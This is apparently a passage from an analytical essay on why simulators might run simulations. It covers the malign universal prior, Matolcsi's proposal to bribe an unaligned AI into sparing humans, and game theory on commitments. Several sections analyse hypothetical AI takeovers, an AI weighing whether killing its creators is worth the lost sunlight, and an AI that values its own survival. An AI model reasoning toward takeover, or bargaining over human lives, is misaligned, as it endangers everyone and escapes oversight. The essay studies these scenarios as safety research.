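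Christiano retells the argument as a story in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. A very old civilisation finds that its physics matches a tiny computer program. It uses a small part of its resources to work out who might be using the universal prior and how its own universe might contribute to their forecasts. It then writes messages in every form that might count, from high-energy physics experiments to enormous structures in space. It never finds out whether this works, but carries on indefinitely. It could use fewer resources by making the attempt with a probability of only 1 per cent, which would divide its weight in the forecast by 100, a loss of about 7 bits.

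These simulators can't succeed by bluffing, because an ideal predictor takes account of everything each program does, including the one that contains them. If they planned to write the messages but didn't, the program's output would be different and the forecast wouldn't change. The predictor therefore perfectly meets the visibility condition that humans fail to meet in Roko's case. The simulators have a reason to write the messages at the time they write them, so precommitment adds little to the explanation. They do, however, need to care about what happens in a universe they will never see.

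*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody inside one of these programs could use it or simulate anyone else using it. Any real predictor would have to rely on an approximation. If it had to guess what the simulators do instead of running their universe in full, they might again be able to influence it without running the simulations they committed to.

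One commenter on Christiano's story doubted that rational simulators would try to influence the output, because they couldn't know which of their actions affected it. In the commenter's example, a universe's program has 80 output instructions, each with three possible forms, so the simulators face 3⁸⁰ possibilities and have no evidence to choose between them. The commenter argued that a rational agent wouldn't stake its resources on a random guess. Christiano replied that the simulators could try many channels at once and ignore the ones they had no control over. They would only need to do better than the competing programs, which have to locate one ordinary camera on Earth that nobody designed to be easy to find.

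Cole Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument but partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. He had originally thought that if a sound method of prediction gives weight to the possibility of a simulation, people should too, in which case there is no attack. But the universal prior doesn't include the assumption that the predictor is a physical object in the world it is predicting. Under the prior, the data might as well come from the inside of a star as from a robot's camera, so a program has to use extra bits to pick out the camera. The simulators would only simulate decision-makers, so a program that runs through their universe needs far fewer of those extra bits.

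Wyeth also quotes a calculation by Dai for the case where the two universes have the same laws of physics. A program for the real Predictoria has to specify those laws, Predictoria's starting conditions and the planet's location. A program for a simulated Predictoria has to specify the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and the simulation's location. These programs may be about equally long. If they are, and Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, the simulations together would greatly outweigh the original.

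Wyeth still concludes that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. Adversaria has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants also have to care very much about influencing other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. Predictoria has to be able to reason about Adversaria. Predictoria also gains some evidence that it isn't in such a simulation every time an important moment passes without interference.

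In the comments, someone suggested that a predictor could protect itself by refusing to act on such forecasts, since the simulators would then have no reason to produce them. This resembles never giving in to threats. Another commenter objected that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any policy, and the simulators have altered those beliefs. Unlike a target that recognises a threat, a predictor with manipulated beliefs may not realise that there is anything to refuse.

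### Matolcsi's proposal

Matolcsi's promise to reward AIs that spare their makers is the most detailed benevolent case. Both sides make commitments, which are secured in very different ways.

According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the AI would keep its side of the bargain by rewriting its own code. After taking over, it must first make sure that nobody builds another dangerous AI. It must then change its code so that it will never harm the humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only to stop them from wiping themselves out. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. As it spreads through space and nobody stops it, it will gradually become more confident that its world is real, and without the change it would eventually have no reason to spare anyone.

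If the AI does all this in a simulation, the simulators use their own AIs to check that the change will last, then reveal themselves and hand over the ten planets. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed in the takeover, but would still give two planets to an AI that left some humans permanently alive and free. An AI that killed everyone but kept their minds running in a virtual world would also get two, provided the copies were conscious. An AI could get another ten by improving the Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't object to.

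Planets are of little use to an AI that cares only about its own survival, so Matolcsi proposes offering it better odds of surviving. It would certainly survive if it handed power to a successor with human values, have a 50 per cent chance if it merely left people alone, and have at most a 25 per cent chance if it harmed them unnecessarily. To avoid rewarding takeovers, the scheme would treat an AI that chose not to take over, and let its developers train it to share human values, at least as well as one that took over and then handed power back.

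The simulators also take on moral obligations. Matolcsi wants everyone they create to end up glad to have existed. The humans in the simulation could be actors from outside it or imitations with no experiences of their own. If neither is possible, the simulated humans should have a good afterlife. The simulators can't avoid these obligations by simulating only unconscious AIs, because a conscious AI in the real world would then know it wasn't in a simulation.

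Matolcsi doesn't think the scheme is a reliable defence. An AI might not take the simulation hypothesis seriously, or might think of so many possible simulators that it can't guess what they want. Its goals might be so repugnant that no decent simulator would help with them. It might also kill a great many people during the takeover, since a better chance of controlling the universe would be worth far more to it than a few planets. Nate Soares also objects that civilisations like ours may succeed too rarely for their offers to matter.

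Nothing comparable holds the humans to their side of the bargain. The people who would have to keep it are those who came through safely, and Matolcsi admits that they may see things differently. He is now afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a tiny part of the universe to prevent it seems an excellent deal. A million years after a happy outcome, he might have become a total utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, and see no sense in giving up ten planets to save one elsewhere. He described the commitment he wanted to make as his present self "yelling" at his future self to keep the bargain anyway.

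Dai didn't see what force this could have. A child might vow to spend any future wealth on comic books and action figures, but the adult would ignore it. Matolcsi replied that the adult probably would go along with it if the child had asked for only one hundred-millionth of the money, which is closer to what he is asking of his descendants. Dai answered that an adult might indulge the child out of uncertainty about what people owe their former selves, but people in the distant future may no longer be uncertain. He added that present-day adults get less benefit from each extra dollar, so they hardly notice a tiny loss, but utilitarians who turn resources directly into wellbeing would lose just as much from giving up the last hundred-millionth as from any other.

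The successful humans might refuse to give up planets because they have learned that they won, or because their values have changed. Updateless reasoning helps only with the first problem. If winning and losing were equally likely at the outset, someone who would give up 1,000 planets to save the people of Earth should adopt a policy of giving up ten if they win, and an updateless person would still follow it after winning. A total utilitarian who thinks the Earth is worth one planet would reject that policy even before knowing the outcome. An updateless agent disregards what it has learned about its situation, but it still acts on its current values. Matolcsi mainly fears that his values will change, so even a convinced updateless reasoner might refuse to give up the planets.

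A strong enough device could deal with both problems, but it would also prevent people from correcting a mistake. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, advised Matolcsi not to commit to the scheme. He thought people should commit only to considering the argument carefully once advanced AI has arrived, and then carry out the scheme if it still seems good. He wrote that acausal trade is potentially "really scary" and that there is no need to make such strong commitments in advance.

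Matolcsi agreed that a blanket commitment would be unwise, given how little anyone understands about acausal blackmail. But he worried that if his future self had nothing at stake, careful thought would conveniently lead him to total utilitarianism. He proposed to go through with the scheme if no serious new downsides emerged and the costs and benefits still looked roughly as they did in 2024. This is a sensible compromise, because it lets him respond to new information without letting him back out merely because he has lost interest. But it is still only a promise, and it doesn't answer Dai's question about what would make anyone keep it.

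Evidential reasoning partly answers this, because Matolcsi sees a link between a civilisation's decision to pay and the decisions of similar civilisations. Soares compared this to a child who sees a firefighter rescue a woman from a burning building and says that he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child may think a little like the firefighter, but he deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for distant civilisations with little in common with ours, but not for worlds that split off from ours recently and contain genetic copies of people alive today.

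If the link is weak, the scheme has a free-rider problem. Suppose 1,000 civilisations succeed and 1,000 lose control to a hostile AI, and each successful one that keeps the promise runs a single simulation. By the earlier calculation, an AI complies if its credence in being simulated is above one in eleven, which requires more than 100 civilisations to keep the promise. If 600 keep it, any one of them could break it without changing any AI's behaviour. A civilisation that expects the others to decide independently therefore has no reason to run its simulation, however much it wants the scheme to succeed.

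The same problem arises if people use simulations to protect themselves. A civilisation that fears it is in a hostile simulation might promise to simulate its own history many times and treat the inhabitants well, so that it would probably be in one of the friendly versions. If it is the original, it will eventually discover that it was never in danger, and will then have to decide whether to recreate a whole planet under stress for no further benefit to itself. If it is in someone else's simulation, its promise won't protect it unless a counterpart in the outside world makes the same promise and keeps it.

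Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted that Matolcsi's scheme needed a commitment except under fairly narrow assumptions. In the comments on Matolcsi's essay, he described the payments as a kind of after-the-fact insurance, in which civilisations that turn out to be competent rescue those that weren't. He also thought that many evolved species would in practice be willing to spend a moderate amount on rescuing others. If he is right, they might pay because they care about the people who would otherwise die, even if no one had promised to beforehand.

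## Simulating others as an end in itself

An agent with a terminal goal of simulating others wants simulations for their own sake. It runs another simulation whenever it values it more than the best alternative use of the resources. A target's beliefs don't affect this comparison, so the problems of visibility and follow-through don't arise.

### How many copies each simulator wants

A committed simulator needs only enough copies to change its target's choice. Suppose that complying loses the target *L* if it is real and gains it *R* if it is in a simulation. If there are *N* copies and the target thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any one of them, it does better by complying when *N* × *R* > *L*. If *L* is 50 and *R* is 1, the simulator needs 51 copies, and a 52nd would be wasted. In Matolcsi's scheme, the reward is so much larger than the loss that a single copy is more than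 enough.

A terminal goal sets no such limit. If each simulation is worth 12 units to the simulator and the alternatives are worth 10, it will continue until it runs out of resources or further simulations are worth less than the alternatives. With some goals, this would happen quickly. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) suggest that an AI that wanted to resurrect the dead might need to simulate the past only once. They estimate that a plan like Nelson's would require perhaps trillions of simulations, because it would have to create doubt in every possible hostile AI.

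A large number of simulations is therefore weak evidence of a terminal goal. The two kinds of simulator differ more clearly in how they respond when their targets change. If *L* doubled, a committed simulator would need about twice as many copies and might give up, while one with a terminal goal would carry on as before.

### Interest in ancestors

The best-known proposal about why anyone would simulate people like us comes from Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument. Greene (2018) explains in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that the argument leaves three possibilities: almost all advanced civilisations lack interest in simulating their ancestors, almost all civilisations die out before they can do so, or we are probably in such a simulation. Greene gives a conservative estimate that one computer could simulate all of human history a million times every second.

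At that speed, very few civilisations would need to be interested in running simulations. Some might abstain for fear that their own simulators would shut them down for it. But *The Simulation Argument*, a website about the debate, points out that most people like us could still be simulated if even a tiny fraction of advanced civilisations cared more about creating simulations than about reducing this risk.

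A historian may simulate ancestors to learn something, while a descendant may do so as a terminal goal, simply wanting them to live again. The descendant would presumably want to reproduce the past faithfully, and intervening to reward or punish people would make the simulation less faithful. The descendant's treatment of them therefore wouldn't depend on their choices, at least until the simulation ended.

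Turchin and colleagues argue that most benevolent AIs would refuse to recreate a past that contained so much suffering, so if our world has a simulator, it is probably more or less indifferent to suffering. They allow for one exception, a benevolent AI that switches off people's experiences whenever their pain becomes intense and leaves them with false memories of having felt it.

### Happy lives and rescued ones

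A simulator might also want to create as much happiness as it can. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, suggests that much of the future's potential value lies in simulated paradises, because digital minds would probably take fewer resources to create than biological ones and could have far more experiences. This depends on digital minds being conscious, which Saad regards as uncertain. A simulator that cared only about total happiness would have no reason to withhold it from anyone who behaved badly, unless their behaviour made others unhappy.

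In *Back to the Future*, Alexey Turchin, the lead author of the 2019 paper, asks how a benevolent superintelligence could help people who suffered in the past or are suffering somewhere it can't reach. His proposed answer relies on uncertainty about self-location, which he calls indexical uncertainty.

Turchin assumes that people persist through similarity and memory, without needing a continuous body or brain. If so, a superintelligence could help a woman trapped in a burning building by creating 1,000 versions of her next moment, in which she remembers the pain but no longer feels it, and giving each of them a happy life from then on. All 1,000 versions would continue her life just as much as the woman in the fire does, so she could be 99.9 per cent confident that her pain was about to stop. Even one new version per second would help, since her chance of still being in the fire after ten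 seconds would be 1 in 1,024.

Turchin's original plan copied the moment of agony. Commenters on the forum version, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, objected that this would create huge numbers of people in intense pain, so he changed the plan to copy only the moment after. One commenter still saw no reason to prefer it to creating happy people from scratch, arguing that if relief makes for an especially good life, the AI could simulate people who falsely believe that someone has just rescued them. Turchin replied that a total utilitarian might not notice the difference, but that for the person in pain the plan would be a rescue.

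This motive is terminal in that the AI would act even if nobody could foresee the rescue. Turchin would include dinosaurs among those rescued. Because the AI wouldn't know who had suffered, it would have to save every possible mind, whatever that mind had done. Only hostile AIs would be treated according to what they did. Turchin suggests the benevolent AI could simulate them and punish any that tortured people. This deterrent is like Nelson's and is separate from the rescue.

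An AI that wants to rescue past sufferers may still not rescue them. Turchin acknowledges that competing with hostile AIs for their victims might take almost all the resources of the observable universe, and that the AI could instead use those resources to create many people who are much happier.

### Entertainment

Hanson (2001) predicts in *How To Live In A Simulation* that stories and entertainment will account for perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations. Entertainment is a borderline case of a terminal goal. The simulation is strictly a means to enjoyment, but the enjoyment is in watching it or taking part, and doesn't require a response from any target.

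How simulated people are treated can depend heavily on the observer's choices, even when the simulator isn't trying to influence anyone elsewhere. Hanson imagines someone from the future attending a simulated party at the turn of the millennium. If the guest goes for a walk, the program may erase everyone at the party and create people in the street instead. If the guest gets bored, the whole simulation may end. Hanson therefore advises anyone who might be in such a simulation to be entertaining and to keep famous people interested, since visitors may prefer to play them.

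Hanson also considers descendants who like to "play a moral God" and reward or punish simulated people for how they lived. This is the clearest case of a terminal goal that leads to conditional treatment. An observer would have to guess which morality these descendants hold. Hanson remarks that they could hardly put much emphasis on humility, although people's moral views are often inconsistent.

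Entertainment may not require many simulations. Greene notes that someone who wants to experience the First World War needs only one or a few simulations, while a researcher who wants to know what caused it needs a very large number. Turchin and colleagues add that most people's lives are probably too boring to make a good game. An ordinary life is therefore some evidence against being the main character of such a game, but not against being a background character.

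### Spite

Saad discusses malevolent actors, who treat harming others as an end in itself. Today they can't easily create new victims, and human biology limits how much anyone can suffer, but simulations could remove both limits. The simulations would also be easier to hide, because a very large one might run on a small computer that nobody outside could inspect.

If a malevolent simulator wants everyone to suffer, its victims can't improve their treatment by choosing differently. If it has a grudge against particular people, it punishes copies of them for what the originals did, so nothing the copies do will help. But if it wants wrongdoers to suffer, it may spare those who behave well.

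### Possible goals and common goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. If he is right, a highly intelligent agent could have any of these goals. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning his life around it. In the same way, a superintelligence could have a final goal that seems pointless to us, such as re-enacting one dinner party, and devote a galaxy's resources to it.

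The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so we can't infer from it which ones are common. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice.

He suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. We might know what its designers intended and trust them to have achieved it. We might know that it began as a copy of a human brain and inherited that person's motives. Or we might work out what would be useful to almost any agent, whatever its final goal. This last method can't show that an agent has a terminal goal of running simulations. If anything, it is slight evidence against simulations, because most agents have other uses for the resources.

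Hanson and Greene predict future simulations from how people use simulations now, which assumes that the simulators something like inherit our motives. This is reasonable if the simulators are our descendants, but Turchin and colleagues think aliens are more likely to be simulating us. Bostrom suggests that aliens from an intelligent social species might share some of our motives, such as resentment of free-riders, but that an artificial mind need not share any of them.

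### The cancellation argument

The creator of a simulation might reward generosity or punish it. If you suspect that you are in a simulation but have no reason to think either more likely, the two possibilities cancel out and you have no reason to change how you act. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and critics of his wager similarly reply that a god might instead reward disbelief.

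Let *p* be the probability that a simulator will reward generosity by an amount *R*, and *q* the probability that one will punish it by the same amount. The prospect of being in a simulation then makes generosity better by

(*p* − *q*) × *R*.

If *p* equals *q*, this is zero no matter how large *R* is, so even an observer certain of being simulated would have no reason to change.

The argument works well against a simulator that someone has just made up, but it requires *p* and *q* to be equal. Not knowing which is larger doesn't make them equal, and if *R* is a billion, a difference between them of one in a hundred million is still worth 10.

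There is also no neutral way to list the possibilities. Someone who considers only simulators that reward kindness and simulators that reward cruelty may give each a probability of one half. If they add simulators that reward cunning, each gets one third. Saad distinguishes this kind of reasoning from dividing one's confidence among similar observers in a world whose contents one already knows. The cancellation argument seems to need a principle that divides confidence evenly among different hypotheses about the world, and such principles face serious objections that the more modest principle about observers avoids.

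Evidence about simulators can also make *p* and *q* unequal. People who imagine themselves as judges usually want to reward kindness, so *p* is probably greater than *q* among simulators that inherited human values.

Turchin's rescue plan faces the same problem, because a hostile AI could use the method in reverse to steal people back from paradise. He assumes that such AIs are very rare, since they would arise from unlikely mistakes, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign in a benevolent AI's goals. As evidence, he points out that most people aren't in agony now. This suggests that torturers don't control most observers' present experiences, but it doesn't rule out simulators that punish people only after they have made their choices.

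### Goals that recommend their own creation

Because people build AIs deliberately, the goals of AIs aren't random in the way the cancellation argument assumes. Some goals would give people a reason to build an AI that has them. Roko's basilisk is the best-known example. Anyone who might be in an AI's simulation has a reason to help create that AI if it would reward simulated people for helping, and a reason not to if it would punish them for helping. AIs that would reward help should therefore be more common than AIs that would punish it.

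In a more general version, the simulator looks beyond its own past and simulates many civilisations, including some that never existed. It rewards those that build AIs with the same goal. This is harder to resist than Roko's AI. If everyone on a planet refused to build Roko's AI, it would never exist there and nobody would be punished. But a planet that refuses to build the more general simulator can't stop other planets from building it, and may already be in one of its simulations.

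Milder versions would probably spread more easily than cruel ones, because people tend to stop thinking about horrifying possibilities and find it hard to cooperate on something they can't bear to discuss. A milder simulator could also simulate more copies, since punishing someone for 100,000 years takes about a thousand times the resources of punishing them for 100 years. More copies would make each observer more confident of being in a simulation.

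For such a goal to become over-represented, potential creators have to foresee it, decide to act on it and succeed in building an AI that has it. They needn't do so often. Suppose that 10 per cent of civilisations foresee the goal, 5 per cent of those act on it, and 20 per cent of those succeed. One civilisation in 1,000 then builds the AI. If the opposite goal arises only by accident, in one civilisation in a million, the goal that creators choose deliberately is a thousand times as common.

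Foresight is harder than this calculation suggests, because a goal of rewarding creators could be combined with almost any other aim. One AI might reward generosity and its own creation, another might reward selfishness and its own creation, and each might punish people for building the other. The cancellation argument would apply again to a potential creator who thought the two equally likely. Selection favours goals that reward creators, but it isn't obvious from this what else those goals would contain.

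Creators also need to think that such simulators are already fairly common. Suppose they lose 5 by building the AI if they are real and gain 100 if they are in one of its simulations. They should expect to gain from building it only if they put the probability that they are in such a simulation above 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. If every civilisation starts below that figure, none of them builds the AI and their low estimates prove correct. If they all start well above it, many build the AI and their high estimates may prove correct too. This explains how such a goal could stay common, but not how it would become common.

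Turchin observes that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has given in to Roko's basilisk. This is weak evidence about creators in general, because it comes from one civilisation and a particularly unpleasant version of the idea. A policy of never giving in to threats would also protect creators from versions that rely on punishment, but it would give them no reason to refuse a reward.

There is a further obstacle whether or not creators can control an AI's goals. If they fail, the AI may have a goal that nobody chose, and selection through their intentions then has little effect. If they can control its goals, building an AI that shares their own values is an attractive alternative, and they lose nothing by choosing it if they are in the real world.

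### Would an AI spare its creators in case it is being tested?

A discussion on LessWrong raises the same problem of symmetry, but with an AI as the observer that may be simulated. *Alignment by default* responds to an argument by Yudkowsky about a superintelligence that builds a shell around the sun to collect its light. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce the light it collects by only 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky argued that people shouldn't expect the superintelligence to spare them merely because the loss is small.

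The post asks whether the AI would assign a higher probability than that to being in a simulation designed to test whether it spares its creators. It adds that the AI would refuse to lower this probability even if it found evidence that its world was real. An AI that would turn on people as soon as it found such evidence might fail the test, because the testers couldn't trust it.

A commenter objected that someone might simulate the AI "for literally any reason", including to test whether it would kill its creators or how well it could design the shell. The AI would have to compare the total probability of tests that reward sparing people with that of tests that reward actions that kill them. The author replied that other tests might favour sparing people, such as a test of whether the AI could trade with its creators, and that nobody could say which total was larger. The commenter answered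 that the AI could trade with people and then kill them, so human survival would require a much more specific test.

The author then revised the argument to say that hardly anyone would create a simulation specifically to reward an AI for killing its creators. In most other tests, their deaths would be a by-product that the AI could avoid while losing almost nothing. The commenter gave a counterexample in which a more powerful AI runs simulations to find the best way to get rid of humanity, then uses it in the real world.

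The revised argument is better than this reply suggests, because tests differ in how heavily they would penalise sparing people. If the simulator gives each shell design a mark, leaving a gap to spare people lowers the mark by only about one part in two billion. If the simulator keeps only the best design, the same gap could lose the AI everything. Let *s* be the probability of a test that rewards sparing people and *k* the probability of one in which sparing them loses the AI everything. If passing is worth as much to the AI as its whole income, it should spare them when *s* − *k* is greater than about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

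It is very unlikely that *s* and *k* differ by so little, so the possibility of a test would probably matter more to the AI than the lost sunlight. It is hard to know which is larger. Civilisations that fear their own AIs have an obvious reason to test for mercy, which suggests that *s* is larger. But this assumes that the simulators resemble the AI's apparent creators, and they might instead be other AIs with no interest in human survival.

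Sunlight may also be the smallest of the AI's potential losses. Other commenters pointed out that people might fight back during its takeover or later build a rival AI. The author answered that the AI could spare people and prevent them from building a rival, at a negligible loss. That would be easiest for an AI already too powerful for people to threaten, so on this argument, a more powerful AI might be more likely to spare them.

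## Commitments that are installed as goals

A simulator that expects to back out of a commitment to run a simulation can guard against this by giving itself a lasting desire to run it. In the worked example, running the simulation uses up resources worth 10, so a simulator that has altered itself beforehand to value the simulation at 12 for its own sake will go ahead. It could also build a successor with this desire and put the successor in charge. Either way, the two explanations are hard to separate, because the agent that runs the simulation has running it as a terminal goal, but only because of an earlier commitment.

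In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom expects most agents to protect their final goals from change, but points out that others may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust. Such an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify the change.

### A manager who likes price wars

Economists who study the same manoeuvre in business call it strategic delegation. Suppose one firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself and a rival is deciding whether to enter. If the rival enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it by starting a price war. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the incumbent's owner, to the rival, and to a manager who values the firm's profits but also gets an extra 5 from fighting.

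| Outcome | Owner | Manager | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The rival enters and the incumbent accommodates | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The rival enters and the incumbent fights | 1 | 6 | −2 |

An owner who makes the decision herself will accommodate, because she gets 4 from accommodating and only 1 from fighting. The rival foresees this and enters, so the owner gets 4. If she puts the manager in charge, he will fight, because he gets 6 from fighting and only 4 from accommodating. The rival then expects to lose 2 by entering and stays out. The owner gets 10 because she has handed the decision to someone whose preferences she doesn't share.

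The economist John Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, uses an entry example with payoffs in the same order to show that firms that aim to maximise profit don't necessarily earn the most. In the model from *Entry Deterrence and Strategic Delegation*, owners reward managers for market share as well as profit, so the manager needn't have an unusual temperament. An incumbent can use this incentive to keep a rival out and then act as a pure monopolist.

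Schelling (1956) had already described the general tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining*, where he observed that a negotiator can bring in an agent with different incentives. A motorist can't threaten to sue as convincingly as an insurance company, because the company has to carry out its threats to protect its reputation in later cases. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling adds the example of extortionists who employ sadists to collect the money. A sadist will hurt people who don't pay even when his employer no longer gains by it. In one of the book's numerical examples, a player gets 1 if he keeps the last move and 5 if he irreversibly hands it to someone with different interests. Even if he has to pay that person 2, he is left with 3.

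If the manager values fighting at less than an extra 3, he will still accommodate. If he values it at more than an extra 9, he would rather have a rival to fight than have the market to himself, and he may lure one in and leave the owner with 1. A simulator that designs a goal for itself or a successor must likewise make the desire to punish strong enough to outweigh the resources that punishment uses up, but not so strong that the agent hopes its targets disobey. The goal must also specify how many simulations to run, or the agent may continue long after it has run enough to persuade the target.

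The rival can delegate too. If its manager values entering at an extra 3, he will enter even if he expects a fight, because −2 + 3 is more than the 0 he gets by staying out. This can lead to a commitment race, in which both firms hire such managers before either learns what the other has done. The resulting price war leaves the incumbent with 1 and the rival with −2.

If a manager with a taste for fighting succeeds as a deterrent, he never has to fight, so his taste does the owner no harm. A simulator may have to run the simulation even if the target complies, but in the worked example it is still worthwhile to install the desire to simulate.

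### Emotions and evolved preferences

A preference can work as a commitment even if nobody chose it for that purpose. The economist Robert Frank gives the example of blushing in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people who are known to blush have an advantage wherever others need to trust them. Frank models situations in which people would do better if they could bind themselves to acts that will later seem unattractive, and asks which tastes would help them do so. These tastes are very different from the ones economists usually assume.

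Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari put this idea into an evolutionary model in 1992. In the indirect evolutionary approach, as economists now call it, people choose rationally according to their preferences. Their choices determine how well they do materially, and the preferences of those who do best become more common. As Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt explain, this combines purposeful choice with selection. A preference can spread because of its material results even if the people who have it don't care about those results.

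*Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) surveys what followed. In Güth and Yaari's game, where players know each other's preferences, a preference for reciprocating is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers with a different preference can't do better. Güth and Hartmut Kliemt later showed that trustworthiness may also be stable if others can observe it. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) asks why people retaliate when it is too late to prevent the harm, which is very close to the simulator's problem. Güth answered that people with an incentive to retaliate can do better materially than those without one.

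Which preferences do well depends on the game. Helmut Bester and Güth studied a case in which one player chooses a level of effort *x*, the other chooses *y*, and the first receives

(*b* − *x*)*x* + *cxy*.

The number *c* measures how much each player's effort helps or harms the other. The stable preference puts a weight of 1 − *c*/2 on one's own payoff and *c*/2 on the other player's. If *c* is 0.5, each player gives a quarter of the weight to the other's payoff. Such an altruist works harder than a selfish player would, which makes it worthwhile for the other to work harder too. If *c* is −0.5, the weights are 1.25 and −0.25, so the stable preference is spiteful. Bester and Güth had ruled out spite by assumption, as other economists later pointed out. A simulator that installs a goal because of its effect on others might therefore want either a generous goal or a cruel one.

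Evolution can also favour a preference that makes everybody worse off. Abhijit Banerjee and Weibull studied games in which some people always behave aggressively. In a version that Alger and Weibull describe, two players who both play "hawk" get −1 each and two who both play "dove" get 2 each, while a player who plays hawk against a dove gets 4 and the dove gets nothing. Self-interested players play hawk two thirds of the time against each other and average 2/3. A committed hawk, who always plays hawk, gets 4 against a self-interested player, who recognises the commitment and backs down. But as committed hawks become more common, they meet one another more often. The two types do equally well once committed hawks make up 10/13 of the population, when both average only 2/13.

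### When nobody can see the preference

Most of these results require other people to recognise the preference. Suppose the rival in the entry game can't tell what the manager is like. It should stay out if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that he will fight, but the owner's choice of manager doesn't affect its estimate. She gets 10 with either manager if the rival stays out, but if it enters she gets 4 with an ordinary manager and 1 with one who likes fighting. She therefore does better to hire the ordinary manager, and a rival that understands this will enter.

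Hiring a fighting manager may be worthwhile even if the rival doesn't always recognise him. If the rival recognises him with probability *d*, and enters whenever it doesn't, hiring him is worth 10*d* + (1 − *d*) to the owner, which is more than 4 as long as *d* is above 1/3.

Alger and Weibull show that, in general, if preferences are private and people meet at random in a very large population, material self-interest is stable against any preference that leads to different behaviour. People can't see each other's preferences, so they treat everyone alike, and those whose preferences lead them to the materially best response do best. The result also depends on random meetings. Herold (2003), in *Carrot or Stick?*, finds that preferences for rewarding friendliness and punishing hostility can survive if people interact within separated groups. This might explain where a simulator's motives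 came from, but it doesn't help an isolated simulator influence a target that can't see those motives.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found that observing other people's preferences can matter even if it happens rarely. A prisoner's dilemma from Alger and Weibull's survey shows why. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose a few people in a population of defectors cooperate whenever they are certain they have met another of their kind. If either member of such a pair recognises the other, the two average 2 instead of 1. With everyone else they do no worse than a defector, so they have an advantage however rarely they recognise each other.

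Rare but clear evidence is very different from common but vague evidence. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, strict equilibria such as mutual defection remain stable no matter how often people receive it. When cooperators are rare, someone who looks slightly more like a cooperator than average is still almost certainly a defector. By analogy, a simulator would gain more from a target that occasionally understands its motives completely than from many targets with a vague impression of them.

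Another problem is that agents can fake preferences. Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, accepts that observable preferences work as commitments, but points out that an agent would do even better by appearing to have the preference while remaining self-interested. In the entry game, a manager who only seems to enjoy price wars keeps out the same rivals, and if one enters anyway, he accommodates it and earns the firm 4 instead of 1. If such imitators become common, rivals will stop believing the display. Samuelson concludes that the model would have to let both preferences and signals of preferences evolve, and describes this as an open problem. Frank's blush may be a reasonably good signal because few people can blush at will, but a superintelligence may be able to fake almost any sign of a desire that a weaker target knows how to look for.

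Installing a goal therefore solves the problem of follow-through but not the problem of visibility.

### Present motive and origin

The manager fights because he enjoys it, but the owner put him in charge to keep rivals out. An agent's current motive is different from the reason it came to have that motive, and either can change without the other. Samuelson mentions the human taste for sweet and fatty foods, which was useful in the environment where it evolved but does harm in the modern one. People still eat sugar because they like it, though the original advantage has largely gone.

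A simulator's motive might have a similar history. Suppose a species evolves a strong desire to see wrongdoers suffer, because individuals with that desire are less often cheated by their neighbours. Its distant descendants might then punish simulated wrongdoers, even though no neighbour will hear about it. Nobody committed to running those simulations, and the desire did not evolve to influence simulated people. It is now a terminal goal, but it evolved because it worked as a commitment among neighbours.

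Four tests help separate an agent's present motive from how that motive arose. They are easiest to apply by comparing a reluctant simulator, which runs simulations only because a device forces it to, with a converted one, which now wants to do what it committed to.

In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo holds a prisoner whom he intends to execute. Schelling notes that Angelo has no reason to torture him until the prisoner's sister arrives and Angelo wants something from her. Even then, only the threat is useful to him, so he would lose his reason to torture her brother if she left before he made it. But if he had taught himself to enjoy torture in order to convince her, he would still want to torture her brother after she left. Likewise, an agent that made itself want to simulate others in order to convince an audience would keep simulating them if the audience disappeared. But it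 would never have acquired that desire if it had never expected an audience, so its simulations still count as the result of a commitment under the no-audience test.

A reluctant simulator gets nothing from the simulation, so it would accept any offer in return for its release. A converted one that values the simulation at 12 would refuse an offer worth 11, even though its earlier self would have traded the resources, which it valued at 10, for that offer. The two also differ in who can release them. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but bets someone $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller might pay the other party to cancel the bet. Nobody else can cancel a converted agent's desire to simulate, so anyone who wants to change its behaviour has to satisfy the agent itself.

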